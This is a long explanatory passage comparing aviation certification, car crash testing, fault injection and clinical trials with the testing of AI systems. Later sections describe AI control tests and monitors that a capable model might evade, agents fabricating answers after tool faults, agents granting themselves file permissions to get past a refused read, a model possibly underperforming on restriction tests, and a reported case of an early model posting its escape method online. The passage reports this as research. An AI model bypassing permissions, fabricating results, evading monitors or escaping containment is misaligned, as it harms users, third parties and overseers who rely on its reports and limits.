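The FAA revised its underlying rule in August 2024, in *System Safety Assessments*. The revision grew largely out of advisory work that ended in 2010, and much of it concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. A backup system, for example, may have been broken for months before it is needed. The FAA acknowledged that the old rule did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure followed by just one more could cause a catastrophe.

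Designers must now eliminate serious latent failures as far as is practical, or shorten the time they can stay hidden. Stricter limits apply where two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability that the hidden failure is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000, and once it is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe may not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A design at both limits would have a combined risk of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the allowed 10⁻⁹, so at least one of the two must be below its limit.

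The revision also connects failure probabilities to load margins. Some aircraft have systems that adjust the control surfaces in a gust to reduce the load on the wings, so the load rises if such a system fails. The structure must still have a safety factor after the failure, and its size depends on how likely the failed state is. For the rest of the flight, the factor must be the full 1.5 if the system fails more than once in 1,000 flight hours, but it may be lower for rarer failures. The crew must receive a warning if the factor falls below 1.25. Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator wanted to exclude single failures that a manufacturer could show were extremely improbable. The FAA refused because it requires designers to assume that any single failure will happen.

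### Machine learning in aircraft

European regulators are fitting machine learning into this system. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The rules cover systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) and systems that work together with people (Level 2). Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the separate branches of aviation.

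In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the conditions its makers have approved it for. A runway-recognition system, for example, might be approved only for daylight and clear weather. Makers must also control data quality, test the system's robustness, monitor its performance and link all of this to the ordinary safety assessment. The severity classes can therefore stay the same. If a display that wrongly shows a clear runway could kill everyone on board, the hazard is catastrophic whether the display uses a neural network or hand-written code.

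Level 1 and Level 2 systems both leave a person able to catch mistakes. Boeing relied on the same protection, so makers of these systems will need to test whether pilots notice a wrong answer, especially from a system that is nearly always right.

### Numerical risk targets for AI

A regulator's numerical target for an AI system is useful only if someone can show that the system meets it. Testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for software. Aircraft engineers instead calculate such small probabilities from the failure rates of parts, which requires a list of the ways the system can fail and good evidence that the parts fail independently.

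A narrow component can sometimes meet these conditions. Suppose that a neural network mistakes a taxiway for the runway once in 10,000 landings and that a satellite-navigation check misses one such error in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, an undetected error occurs once in a billion landings. Engineers don't have to list everything that might cause the network's errors. They only need its overall error rate, and they can measure a rate of 1 in 10,000.

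Replacing the navigation check with a second neural network could invalidate the calculation. Two networks trained on similar images may both fail when the sun is low. If the second misses half of the first one's errors, the combined failure rate is 1 in 20,000, or 50,000 times the intended rate. By the FAA's standard, the two networks would count as one component. The same objection applies when an AI developer uses one language model to monitor another, unless tests show that the two models rarely fail on the same inputs.

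This approach is even harder to apply to general-purpose models, because people use them for tasks that their developers never considered, so nobody can list the functions whose failure would be dangerous. British regulators guessed that an aircraft had 100 dangerous failure conditions. Aircraft designs change slowly, and decades of flying have since shown that the guess was good enough. A developer that replaces its models every few months never collects such a record for any of them. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests also would not hold for attackers, who look for the weakest point.

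The unit of exposure also matters. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per request, a chatbot that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. A plane crash can kill only those on board and some people on the ground, but the worst AI failures have no such clear upper limit, so a regulator would also have to decide how much harm each failure may do.

For general-purpose models, a numerical target is therefore more useful for planning safeguards than for proving that a system is safe. If a developer wants no more than one serious incident in ten years and expects 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a year, its safeguards can let through at most one attempt in 10,000. The developer can compare that rate with test results, even if the number of attempts is uncertain. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is easier to apply to these models because it doesn't require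 a probability. A developer would have to assume that the model will eventually do the worst thing it can, and show that something other than the model would prevent a catastrophe.

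## Crash tests, crash-avoidance tests and deaths on the road

Aircraft certification concentrates on preventing accidents, because few people survive the worst ones. Car crashes are far more common, and people survive most of them, so car engineers also work on protecting people in a crash. Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle does this, while crash avoidance refers to the systems that prevent a crash or reduce its speed. A car can be good at one and poor at the other, so engineers test them separately.

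### How a crash test isolates protection

IIHS runs two front crash tests at 40 miles per hour, and the small overlap test is the harsher one for many designs. The car hits a rigid barrier with only 25 percent of its width, as it might hit a tree or a pole, so the impact misses most of the crush zone, the part of the front that absorbs energy by crumpling. The force goes into the front wheel instead, which can end up in the driver's footwell. IIHS at first tested only the driver's side, and carmakers strengthened mainly that side, so in 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger's side too.

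IIHS grades the cabin's structure and the dummy's movement as well as the sensor readings because a dummy has only one size and posture. If its head stops just short of a hard surface, the sensors may record nothing alarming, but a taller driver's head might have hit the surface. Technicians put greasepaint on the dummy's head and legs so that any contact leaves a mark.

The barrier test excludes engine performance but not the vehicle's weight. At 40 miles per hour, a 1,500-kilogram car has about 240 kilojoules of kinetic energy and a 2,500-kilogram pickup has about 400. A good rating shows that each vehicle can absorb its own energy safely, but not how the two would fare in a collision with each other. If they met head-on at 40 miles per hour and locked together, the pickup would push the car backwards at 10 miles per hour. The car's speed would change by 50 miles per hour and the pickup's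 by 30, whereas in the barrier test both change by about 40.

IIHS showed the effect of vehicle size and weight in 2018, when it crashed a small car into a midsize SUV and a minicar into a large car. According to IIHS's *Vehicle size and weight*, both smaller vehicles had good ratings in all five tests relevant to driver protection but performed poorly in these crashes. Frontal crash ratings are therefore useful only for comparing vehicles of similar weight.

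Side ratings can be compared across vehicles of different weights because the crash energy comes from a moving barrier and is the same for every model. The barrier has to resemble real traffic. Because SUVs had become heavier, IIHS increased the barrier's weight from 3,300 to 4,200 pounds and its speed from 31 to 37 miles per hour in 2021, which raised the crash energy by 82 percent.

### Checking the ratings against deaths

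A precise crash rating is of little use if it doesn't predict how people fare in real crashes. In 2005, researchers funded by IIHS compared IIHS frontal ratings with driver deaths on the road. Models rated good generally had fewer driver deaths per registered vehicle than models rated poor, but models with the two middle ratings did not always fall in between.

Deaths per registered vehicle depend on how often a car crashes as well as on how well it protects its driver. To separate these effects, the researchers also compared the outcomes for the two drivers in fatal two-vehicle collisions. In head-on crashes between rated vehicles, the odds of death were about 74 percent lower for the driver of a vehicle rated good than for the driver of one rated poor. The sample was small, and the data were compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 28 to 91 percent. In a broader comparison of two-vehicle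 crashes between similar vehicles, the reduction was 34 percent and was not statistically significant.

IIHS has since analysed 14 years of crashes and puts the reduction at 46 percent in head-on crashes with a similar vehicle. For the small overlap test, it found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of those rated poor. This figure is probably much lower partly because it covers all frontal crashes, many of which are very different from the test.

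The original side test has the best record of predicting driver deaths. Compared with drivers of vehicles rated poor, drivers of those rated marginal were 49 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash, those rated acceptable 64 percent and those rated good 70 percent. Most of the reduction is between poor and marginal.

### Testing crash avoidance

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the car's sensors detect an imminent collision. IIHS tests it by driving the car towards a dummy car and a dummy motorcycle at 31, 37 and 43 miles per hour. Two-thirds of the points are for how much speed the system removes and one-third for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before impact. A car can earn points even if it hits the target, because slowing down makes the crash less severe. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so braking from 40 to 20 miles per hour removes three-quarters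 of the energy the structure and airbags would otherwise have to absorb.

Automatic emergency braking has a large effect on real crashes. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, reports in *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) that automatic braking reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 46 percent in 2015–17 models and by 52 percent in 2021–23 models. PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* reports a reduction of nearly 60 percent in the newest models for crashes that injured someone. One would expect this larger reduction if the brakes also make some of the remaining crashes milder. The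 version that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 9 percent.

Crash-avoidance tests cover fewer conditions than drivers meet on the road. IIHS runs its pedestrian tests on dry asphalt, and until 2022 it ran them only in daylight. It added a night test after finding that the systems worked poorly in the dark. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for other conditions in which systems may work poorly, using data on 495,253 front-to-rear crashes. Among the striking vehicles, those with automatic braking were overrepresented in crashes on curved roads, on wintry surfaces and with older drivers. This could happen even if the system doesn't make such crashes more likely, because preventing many ordinary crashes leaves a larger share that happened in difficult conditions. PARTS could not tell whether a system was switched on, and it presents the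 results as places to look for improvements, not as estimates of effectiveness.

Track tests of antilock brakes gave a misleading picture of their effect on fatal crashes. The system releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second to stop the wheels from locking, so that the driver can still steer. Expert drivers on test tracks found that it improved stability and often shortened stopping distances, especially on wet surfaces. But data from the early 1990s showed about 28 percent more fatal run-off-road crashes for cars with antilock brakes than for cars without them. Many drivers did not yet know that they had to keep pressing the pedal, and safety organisations set out to teach them.

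The problem had shrunk but not disappeared in crashes from 1995 to 2007, which Kahane and Dang (2009) analysed for NHTSA in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*. Fatal run-off-road crashes were still 9 percent more common in cars with antilock brakes, and 34 percent more common on wet, snowy or icy roads, where the system should have helped most. Kahane and Dang had no convincing explanation for the increase. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13 percent, and the net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Antilock brakes did reduce crashes of all severities by 6 percent in cars, so whether they improved safety depends on which harms are counted and who suffers them.

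Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when the car starts to slide, has a far better record. Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, compared the last model years without the system with the first ones that had it. He did not know how far people had driven each car, so he used a control group of fatal crashes that the system could hardly have prevented, such as those in which another driver hit a stopped car. The figures for passenger cars were:

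| | Without stability control | With stability control |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal rollovers | 353 | 98 |
| Control-group crashes | 1,437 | 986 |
| Rollovers per control-group crash | 0.246 | 0.099 |

Fatal rollovers fell by about 60 percent relative to the control group. When other single-vehicle crashes were included, except collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, Kahane estimated reductions of 38 percent for cars and 56 percent for pickups, SUVs and vans. He found no significant effect on fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, probably because drivers usually haven't lost control before hitting them.

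### Two death rates for each vehicle

IIHS also calculates the rate of driver deaths on the road for each model, in deaths per million registered vehicle years (one vehicle registered for one year is one vehicle year). It has published these rates about every three years since 1989, and since 2023 it has also published the rate at which drivers of other vehicles die in crashes with each model. The latest results, in *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026), cover deaths from 2021 to 2024 in 2023 models and earlier ones of essentially the same design.

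IIHS adjusts the rates for the age and sex of drivers. The formula for a model's own drivers, from IIHS's *Procedure for calculating driver death rates by vehicle make and series* (2026), is

adjusted rate = raw rate × (1 + 1.48P) / 1.30

where P is the share of women aged 25 to 64 among the drivers who died in that model. Women in this group die less often at the wheel than other drivers do, so if they make up many of a model's deaths, the vehicle is probably more dangerous than its raw rate suggests. The formula lowers the rate by 23 percent if P is zero, leaves it almost unchanged if P is 20 percent and raises it by 34 percent if P is half.

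IIHS does not adjust its death rates for speed or mileage, so a car driven twice as far as another with the same risk per mile will have twice the death rate. Chance can also affect the rates of individual models, which need only 100,000 vehicle years to be included. With that little exposure, a model with a true rate of 10 deaths per million vehicle years has about a 37 percent chance of recording no deaths, so the six models with a rate of zero are not necessarily the six safest.

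| Vehicle | Deaths of its drivers | Deaths of drivers in other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 37 | 53 |
| Minicars | 158 | 55 |
| Very large pickups | 24 | 110 |
| Large luxury cars | 26 | 50 |
| Dodge Charger HEMI, two-wheel drive | 127 | 161 |

Very large pickups protect their own drivers better than average, but other drivers die in crashes with them at twice the average rate. Minicar drivers die at more than four times the average rate, while their cars pose about average danger to other drivers. The average death rate is higher for other drivers than for a vehicle's own drivers, partly because many of the other drivers were in older vehicles that offered less protection.

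The Charger HEMI, a large car with a powerful engine, is dangerous both to its own drivers and to other people. Its weight alone would not explain this, because weight tends to protect a vehicle's own driver. Fast or aggressive driving would explain it, and IIHS president David Harkey says that sports and muscle cars are "dangerous mainly because of how they're driven". The engine plays no part in the crash test, but it affects deaths on the road through who chooses the car and how they drive it.

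Horsepower alone does not explain the difference, however. In the previous round, IIHS's *Latest driver death rates highlight dangers of muscle cars* (2023) compared entry-level muscle cars of 275 to 305 horsepower with two luxury models, the Audi A4 and Mercedes E-Class, of 241 to 252. The two groups had similar power for their weight, yet the muscle cars had some of the highest driver death rates and the luxury cars some of the lowest. IIHS suspects that the muscle cars' image and marketing encourage aggressive driving. But crash-avoidance systems were more often standard on the luxury cars, and the Dodge Challenger had only a marginal rating in the small overlap test, so driving style probably explains only part of the difference in death rates.

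Differences between versions of a single model are harder to attribute to design. In the 2026 results, the two-wheel-drive Volkswagen Atlas, an SUV, had an other-driver death rate of 94, while the four-wheel-drive version had a rate of 13. IIHS gives both the same crash rating, and their own drivers died at similar, very low rates of 5 and 7. Chance and differences in where and how people drive the two versions may each explain some of the sevenfold gap.

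The average driver death rate also rose, from 28 for 2011 models to 37 for 2023 models, while cars did better in crash tests. More people died on American roads over much of that period, so the increase does not show that the stronger cabins failed, but it does mean that nobody can infer a car's crashworthiness directly from the number of people who die in it.

### Protecting occupants and protecting others

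Adding weight to a vehicle can protect the people inside it while endangering those outside, but IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) found that the trade-off depends on how heavy the vehicle already is. The average vehicle in the study weighed 4,000 pounds, or about 1,800 kilograms. For cars lighter than that, each extra 500 pounds meant 17 fewer deaths among their own drivers per million registered vehicle years and at most one more death in the cars they hit. For pickups heavier than average, the same increase meant at most one fewer death among their own drivers and seven more deaths in other cars, measured at the same rate.

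Carmakers have reduced the danger to others by changing the shape of vehicles as well as their weight. Older SUVs and pickups tended to ride over a car's crumple zone because their energy-absorbing structures were too high to meet it. From 2009, carmakers lined up these structures under a voluntary agreement that IIHS helped arrange. They also strengthened cars and added side airbags. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90 percent more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. In 2017–22, they were 20 percent more likely to. Pickups improved less and remained almost twice as deadly to people in cars as other cars were.

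A barrier test could not have measured this improvement, because it does not measure the risk to people in another vehicle. A front rating shows how well a pickup protects its occupants, and a manufacturer could improve that rating while making the pickup more dangerous to everyone else.

### Limiting the damage from AI failures

To measure crashworthiness in an AI system, testers would assume that it has already failed or been misused, and measure how much damage follows. Most AI safety tests measure only how often failures occur, such as how often a model complies with a harmful request or an attacker takes control of it. Few of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed grade severity, and grading a harmful answer falls far short of measuring its consequences.

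AI control researchers come closer to testing crashworthiness. They assume that a model may be working against its operators and test whether monitoring and restrictions can still stop it. But they usually report how often a forbidden act gets past these safeguards, which is closer to measuring crash avoidance.

The damage from a successful attack is sometimes easy to estimate. Suppose an attacker takes control of a company's AI agent that can issue refunds and send emails. If the agent can issue 50 refunds of $200 an hour and staff notice after two hours, the company can lose 50 × $200 × 2 = $20,000. At 600 emails an hour, the agent may also send fraudulent messages to 1,200 strangers. In this invented example, the estimated damage does not depend on how often attackers succeed, just as a car's crash rating does not depend on how often it crashes.

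A cap of $5,000 a day on refunds would reduce the company's maximum loss by three-quarters but would not protect the strangers. Testers should therefore report damage to users and damage to third parties separately, as IIHS does with its two death rates. Companies will readily pay to protect users, but someone may have to require them to protect third parties. For example, when an early version of Claude Mythos Preview posted its escape method on public websites, the people most at risk were outsiders to the test.

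That escape also shows why the calculation is not enough. A capable agent may find a way around its limits or do more harm within them. Crash testers can leave the engine out of a test, but an AI system's ability affects how much harm it can do.

Testers could deal with this by attacking every company's restrictions with the same standard agent, as IIHS hits the side of every car with the same barrier. The results would then compare only the restrictions, whichever model each company uses. The standard agent would have to become more capable over time, just as IIHS made its barrier heavier. Each company would also need to test its restrictions with its own model, instructed to do as much damage as it can, because restrictions that contain the standard agent may not contain a stronger one. This test resembles the front crash test, in which a heavier vehicle has to withstand a harder impact.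 However, a model might refuse the instructions or do less damage than it could, which would make the restrictions look stronger than they are.

These tests suit agents that act through channels their operators control, where an operator can, for example, cap refunds or disconnect a network. Operators can't take back instructions for making a poison once a user has read them, so almost all the protection against that kind of misuse has to come before the model answers. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, lose most of their ability to limit damage, since anyone can then run the model without the developer's restrictions.

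## Fault injection and fail-safe tests

Crash tests measure what happens after a crash, and fault injection applies the same approach to control systems on a smaller scale. Engineers disable a sensor, cut a wire or corrupt a number in a computer's memory, then observe how the rest of the system responds. Ordinary performance tests seldom show this response because nothing goes wrong in most of them.

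### Faults, errors and failures

Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish between failures, errors and faults in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

A car's accelerator pedal, for example, may have two sensors that report its position to a controller. A corroded connector on one of them is a fault. If the fault makes the controller store a position of 60 percent while the driver is barely touching the pedal, the stored number is an error. If the engine then surges, the surge is a failure.

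The chain can stop before it reaches a failure. The faulty connector may have no effect until a bump in the road breaks the contact, or the controller may detect that the two sensors disagree and discard the wrong reading. The chain can also continue from one component to the next. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie calls the links in this chain activation (from fault to error), propagation (from error to failure) and causation (from one component's failure to a new fault elsewhere).

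### A fault-injection experiment step by step

To test the accelerator pedal, engineers first choose the faults. One sensor might read 20 percent too high, stick at its last value or stop sending a signal, or a bit might flip in the controller's memory. They then choose the workload, meaning what the car is doing at the time. A stuck sensor makes no difference while the driver holds the pedal still, but it matters once the driver lifts off. Next they choose the points of injection, such as the wiring or the memory, and when each fault begins. Finally they decide what to record, for example the throttle position, the warning lamp and the controller's reaction time. They repeat each drive without a fault for comparison.

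An invented set of 5,000 injections might turn out like this:

| Outcome | What happens in the car | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | Nothing, for example because the flipped bit was in unused memory | 4,000 |
| Detected and handled | The controller switches to the good sensor and lights the warning lamp | 850 |
| Safe shutdown | The engine drops to idle | 140 |
| Dangerous failure | The engine surges | 10 |

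Coverage is the probability that a system detects and handles a fault, given that the fault has occurred. Of the 1,000 faults that had an effect, the controller detected and handled 990, so its coverage is 99 percent. If the engineers also counted the masked faults, which had no effect, as successes, coverage would rise to 99.8 percent without any change to the car, so they need to state which faults they counted.

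The 99 percent is also only an estimate. With 990 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 98.2 to 99.5 percent. Even after n trials without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3/n. Engineers therefore need about 3,000 trials in a row without a miss to show coverage of at least 99.9 percent.

### Why coverage can matter more than redundancy

Suppose that a system has two units, either of which can do the whole job, and that each fails with probability p = 0.001 per mission. If the failures are independent, both units fail in about one mission in a million. But the second unit helps only if the system notices that the first has failed and switches over correctly. With coverage c, the probability that the system fails is roughly

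p² + 2p(1 − c)

At 99 percent coverage, the first term is 10⁻⁶ and the second is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Mishandled single faults therefore contribute twenty times as much as double failures. A third unit would make things worse because it would add more faults to handle, raising the second term to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Raising coverage to 99.9 percent would reduce the two-unit total from 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶.

A normal performance test would reveal almost none of this. On average, one of the two units fails once in 500 missions, and a fault is mishandled once in 50,000. A system with 90 percent coverage would probably perform as well over 100 test missions as one with 99 percent.

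Carmakers work to a similar figure. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D by how badly they could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. For grade D, which typically includes unintended steering, the 2018 edition's target is that at least 99 percent of random hardware faults, weighted by how often they occur, are either covered by a safety mechanism or unable to cause the hazard on their own. The standard also highly recommends fault injection in hardware integration tests for grades C and D. The 99 percent target does not apply to software design mistakes, which don't occur at random.

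### The Ballista tests of operating systems

Software can also receive faulty data from other software. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) describes how researchers in Carnegie Mellon University's Ballista project tested ten operating systems' handling of such data. They called up to 233 functions that programs use for tasks such as opening or reading a file, giving each function combinations of valid and invalid values. The function that reads a file takes three inputs, for which they had 13, 15 and 16 test values, so they tested it with 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 combinations.

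Writing out the correct response to every test would have been impractical, so a function passed if it did not crash or hang. In each system, between 42 and 63 percent of the functions failed at least one test. Averaged over all functions, the share of failed tests ranged from 10 percent for IBM's AIX to 23 percent for QNX, a system designed for real-time control.

HP-UX failed an average of 13 percent of tests and NetBSD 16 percent, but these averages left out the worst outcome, a crash of the whole operating system. The researchers could not include such crashes because they could destroy the test records. A single bad call could crash all of HP-UX, while no test did that to NetBSD.

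The 1998 tests also missed silent failures, in which a function accepts bad input and reports success. In *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, Koopman and DeVale (2000) looked for these failures in 15 systems. About 6 to 19 percent of tests with exceptional input produced no sign of an error. A silent failure can be more dangerous than a crash because the calling program continues with a wrong result.

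### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a state in which it can do no harm. A railway signal turns red and a lift's brakes clamp when the power fails. The service fails and passengers are delayed, but nobody is hurt. A fail-operational system, such as an airliner's flight controls, has to keep working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance, because stopping would be dangerous.

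Coverage depends on which outcomes count as successes. In the pedal experiment, letting the engine drop to idle counted as a success because the driver can usually coast to the roadside. If the engine had to keep running, only 850 of the 1,000 faults would count as handled, for a coverage of 85 percent.

A fail-safe design needs a known safe state that the system can reach before a fault causes harm. Designers can be wrong about which state is safe. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi's software misclassified the event as a side collision and pulled over to the kerb, which was meant to be the safe response but dragged her about six metres.

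### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

The main objection to fault injection is that engineers choose the faults. Suppose that a controller handles 99.9 percent of memory errors but only 80 percent of plausible but wrong sensor readings. Engineers who inject only memory errors will report 99.9 percent coverage. If one real fault in ten is a wrong sensor reading of this kind and the rest are memory errors, true coverage is 97.9 percent, and about twenty times as many faults go unhandled as the test indicates. More trials with memory errors would narrow the confidence interval around 99.9 percent but would not correct the estimate.

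In *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, Johansson, Suri and Murphy compared flipped bits, invalid values and random data at the boundary between an operating system and its device drivers. They noted that the type of error chosen affects both the precision and the running time of the evaluation.

One reply is that a weakness is worth finding even if nobody knows how often it will matter. Kropp and colleagues say they did not aim to predict failure rates in normal use. Another reply is that engineers can weight each type of fault by how often it occurs, if they have failure rates estimated from use. Waiting for real faults is seldom an alternative. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

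Engineers can also make tests more realistic by injecting faults into a running service, so that the workload is real even though the faults are artificial. Netflix did this, and the practice is now known as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents. Some newer tests for agents don't need injected faults. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites one that connects agents to live services, where they run into real usage limits and mismatched data formats.

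These replies justify using fault injection to find weaknesses and compare designs. They give less support for putting a measured coverage into the formula for two units, because that use requires the mix of injected faults to match the mix of real faults.

### Injecting faults into an AI agent's tools

AI agents act through tools, such as programs that read files, query databases or send messages. Researchers can therefore inject a fault between the tool and the agent without altering the model. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) did this with six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, in 1,920 trials on 24 tasks. A faulted run contained a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed input or a result that looked normal but was wrong.

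The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error message, but only 58.8 percent of those with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of comparable trials without a fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Detecting a wrong value requires judgement, such as noticing that a fuel reading exceeds the tank's capacity. Kraishan asked two of the models to check every result, but this made no measurable difference.

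Agents also vary from run to run in a way throttle controllers don't. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9 percent. Without the repeated fault-free runs, the other faults would have looked harmful too.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents real files and databases, injected nine types of fault, and compared the agents' answers from 2,100 runs with the correct ones. An agent could recover and answer correctly, admit that it had no answer, or fabricate one. In one run, an agent received only half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

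Incomplete results were the most dangerous fault, leading agents to fabricate answers in 38.3 percent of runs. When the system refused permission to read the data, the agents fabricated an answer in 15.3 percent of runs and admitted failure in 78.1 percent. Kaynar and colleagues then injected different replies at the same point in the same tasks. The agents fabricated answers in 35.2 percent of runs when the reply contained partial data and in 16.0 percent when it was an explicit refusal, so the difference came from the content of the reply.

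Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested five agents with 12 types of fault, including values that were a week out of date. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used wrong data. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, cite an earlier benchmark in which models tended to invent details missing from the user's request instead of asking for them.

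An agent is not always to blame for believing a false result. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though a later tool call exposed the mistake in only one of them. Ignoring that correction is a worse failure than never receiving it, so testers need to examine the whole run.

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that combined a stronger model with code that checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' output. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent overall, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent for incomplete results. In those cases the monitor often had no mismatch to detect, because a total calculated from half a table agrees with the half the agent received.

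### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

If an agent has only read data, it can stop and report that the data are unavailable without doing harm. Stopping is riskier once it has begun to change things. For example, if an agent moves a patient's appointment by cancelling the old slot and then booking a new one, stopping between the two steps leaves the patient with no appointment. Booking the new slot first is safer, because stopping then leaves the patient with two appointments, which a receptionist can easily correct.

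Even the operator may not know where the agent stopped. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, describes an agent that sends an update to a support ticket but never receives the reply. A retry may apply the update twice, while assuming success may hide that it never happened. Xu tested the software that carries out an agent's actions by replaying recorded model responses and injecting crashes and other faults. In crash and replay trials with known outcomes, three simpler versions of the software each repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials, and the full version did so in none.

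Preventing duplicate actions still left some outcomes unknown. One version gave every action an identifier so that the receiving system could ignore duplicates, but after a crash it did not check whether the action had taken place. It produced no duplicates, but it left the outcome unresolved in all 100 trials in which it crashed just after an action. The full version queried the receiving system and resolved all 100. But it ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version, and when Xu prevented it from saving its records, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The trials reused 24 constructed cases on a system that Xu controlled, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often such problems occur in practice.

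Stopping is a safe state for an agent only if its designers have made it one, for example by putting the task's steps in a safe order and making changes reversible. Testers can check this by interrupting the agent after each step and inspecting the records it was changing. An agent that runs something continuous, such as a hospital's emergency dispatch, needs a fail-operational design in which a person or a simpler program can take over.

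### Whether good recovery shows safety or competence

A high recovery rate may only show that an agent is good at its job. The results from Kaynar and colleagues let us look separately at what each agent does when it doesn't recover. The last column below shows fabricated answers as a share of all runs without a correct answer.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Admitted failure or gave no result | Fabricated share of unsuccessful runs |
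|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 recovered at similar rates, but Haiku was three times as likely to fabricate an answer when it failed. The comparison with the Llama models is less fair, because a weak agent also fails on easy runs, where the fault may be more obvious.

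Safety can also change while competence stays the same. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before they acted, the share of correct answers barely moved, from 45.6 to 45.5 percent, but fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. A test that counted only correct answers would have missed this increase. In Kraishan's results, the reasoning versions of the models noticed faults less often than the ordinary versions, which suggests that more reasoning does not always help. But the difference was clear for only one of the three pairs, the Qwen models, and three pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

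Some recoveries are unsafe. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing the permissions on a file they could not read. Without this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while the smallest Llama model's rose from zero to 4.2 percent. In a company, a refused permission may be a deliberate safeguard, which an agent bypasses if it grants itself access. Testers should count that as a dangerous failure, however good the answer is, and more capable agents are more likely to commit it.

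AI control tests treat the agent as the faulty part. In such a test, a monitor's coverage is the share of known harmful actions that it stops. But a capable model, like a human attacker, might choose actions that the monitor is likely to miss, and it might also recognise the test. The measured coverage is then an upper limit on how well the monitor would do against such a model, unless the testers find harmful actions at least as hard to catch as the ones the model would choose.

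## Clinical trials with separate endpoints for benefit and harm

Unlike engineers, who can inject thousands of faults into a controller, drug researchers cannot cause thousands of heart attacks to find out whether a drug makes them more dangerous. They have to give the drug to volunteers and count the outcomes. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to get either the drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or an older treatment, so a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. An endpoint is an outcome that a trial is designed to measure. Efficacy endpoints measure benefit, such as fewer strokes, and safety endpoints measure harm, such as bleeding.

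Researchers report benefit and harm separately because patients differ in how they weigh the two. A drug that prevents ten strokes and causes five serious bleeds might get the same combined score as one that prevents five strokes and causes no bleeds. A patient who bleeds easily would have good reason to prefer the second.

### Why most trials are too small to measure harm

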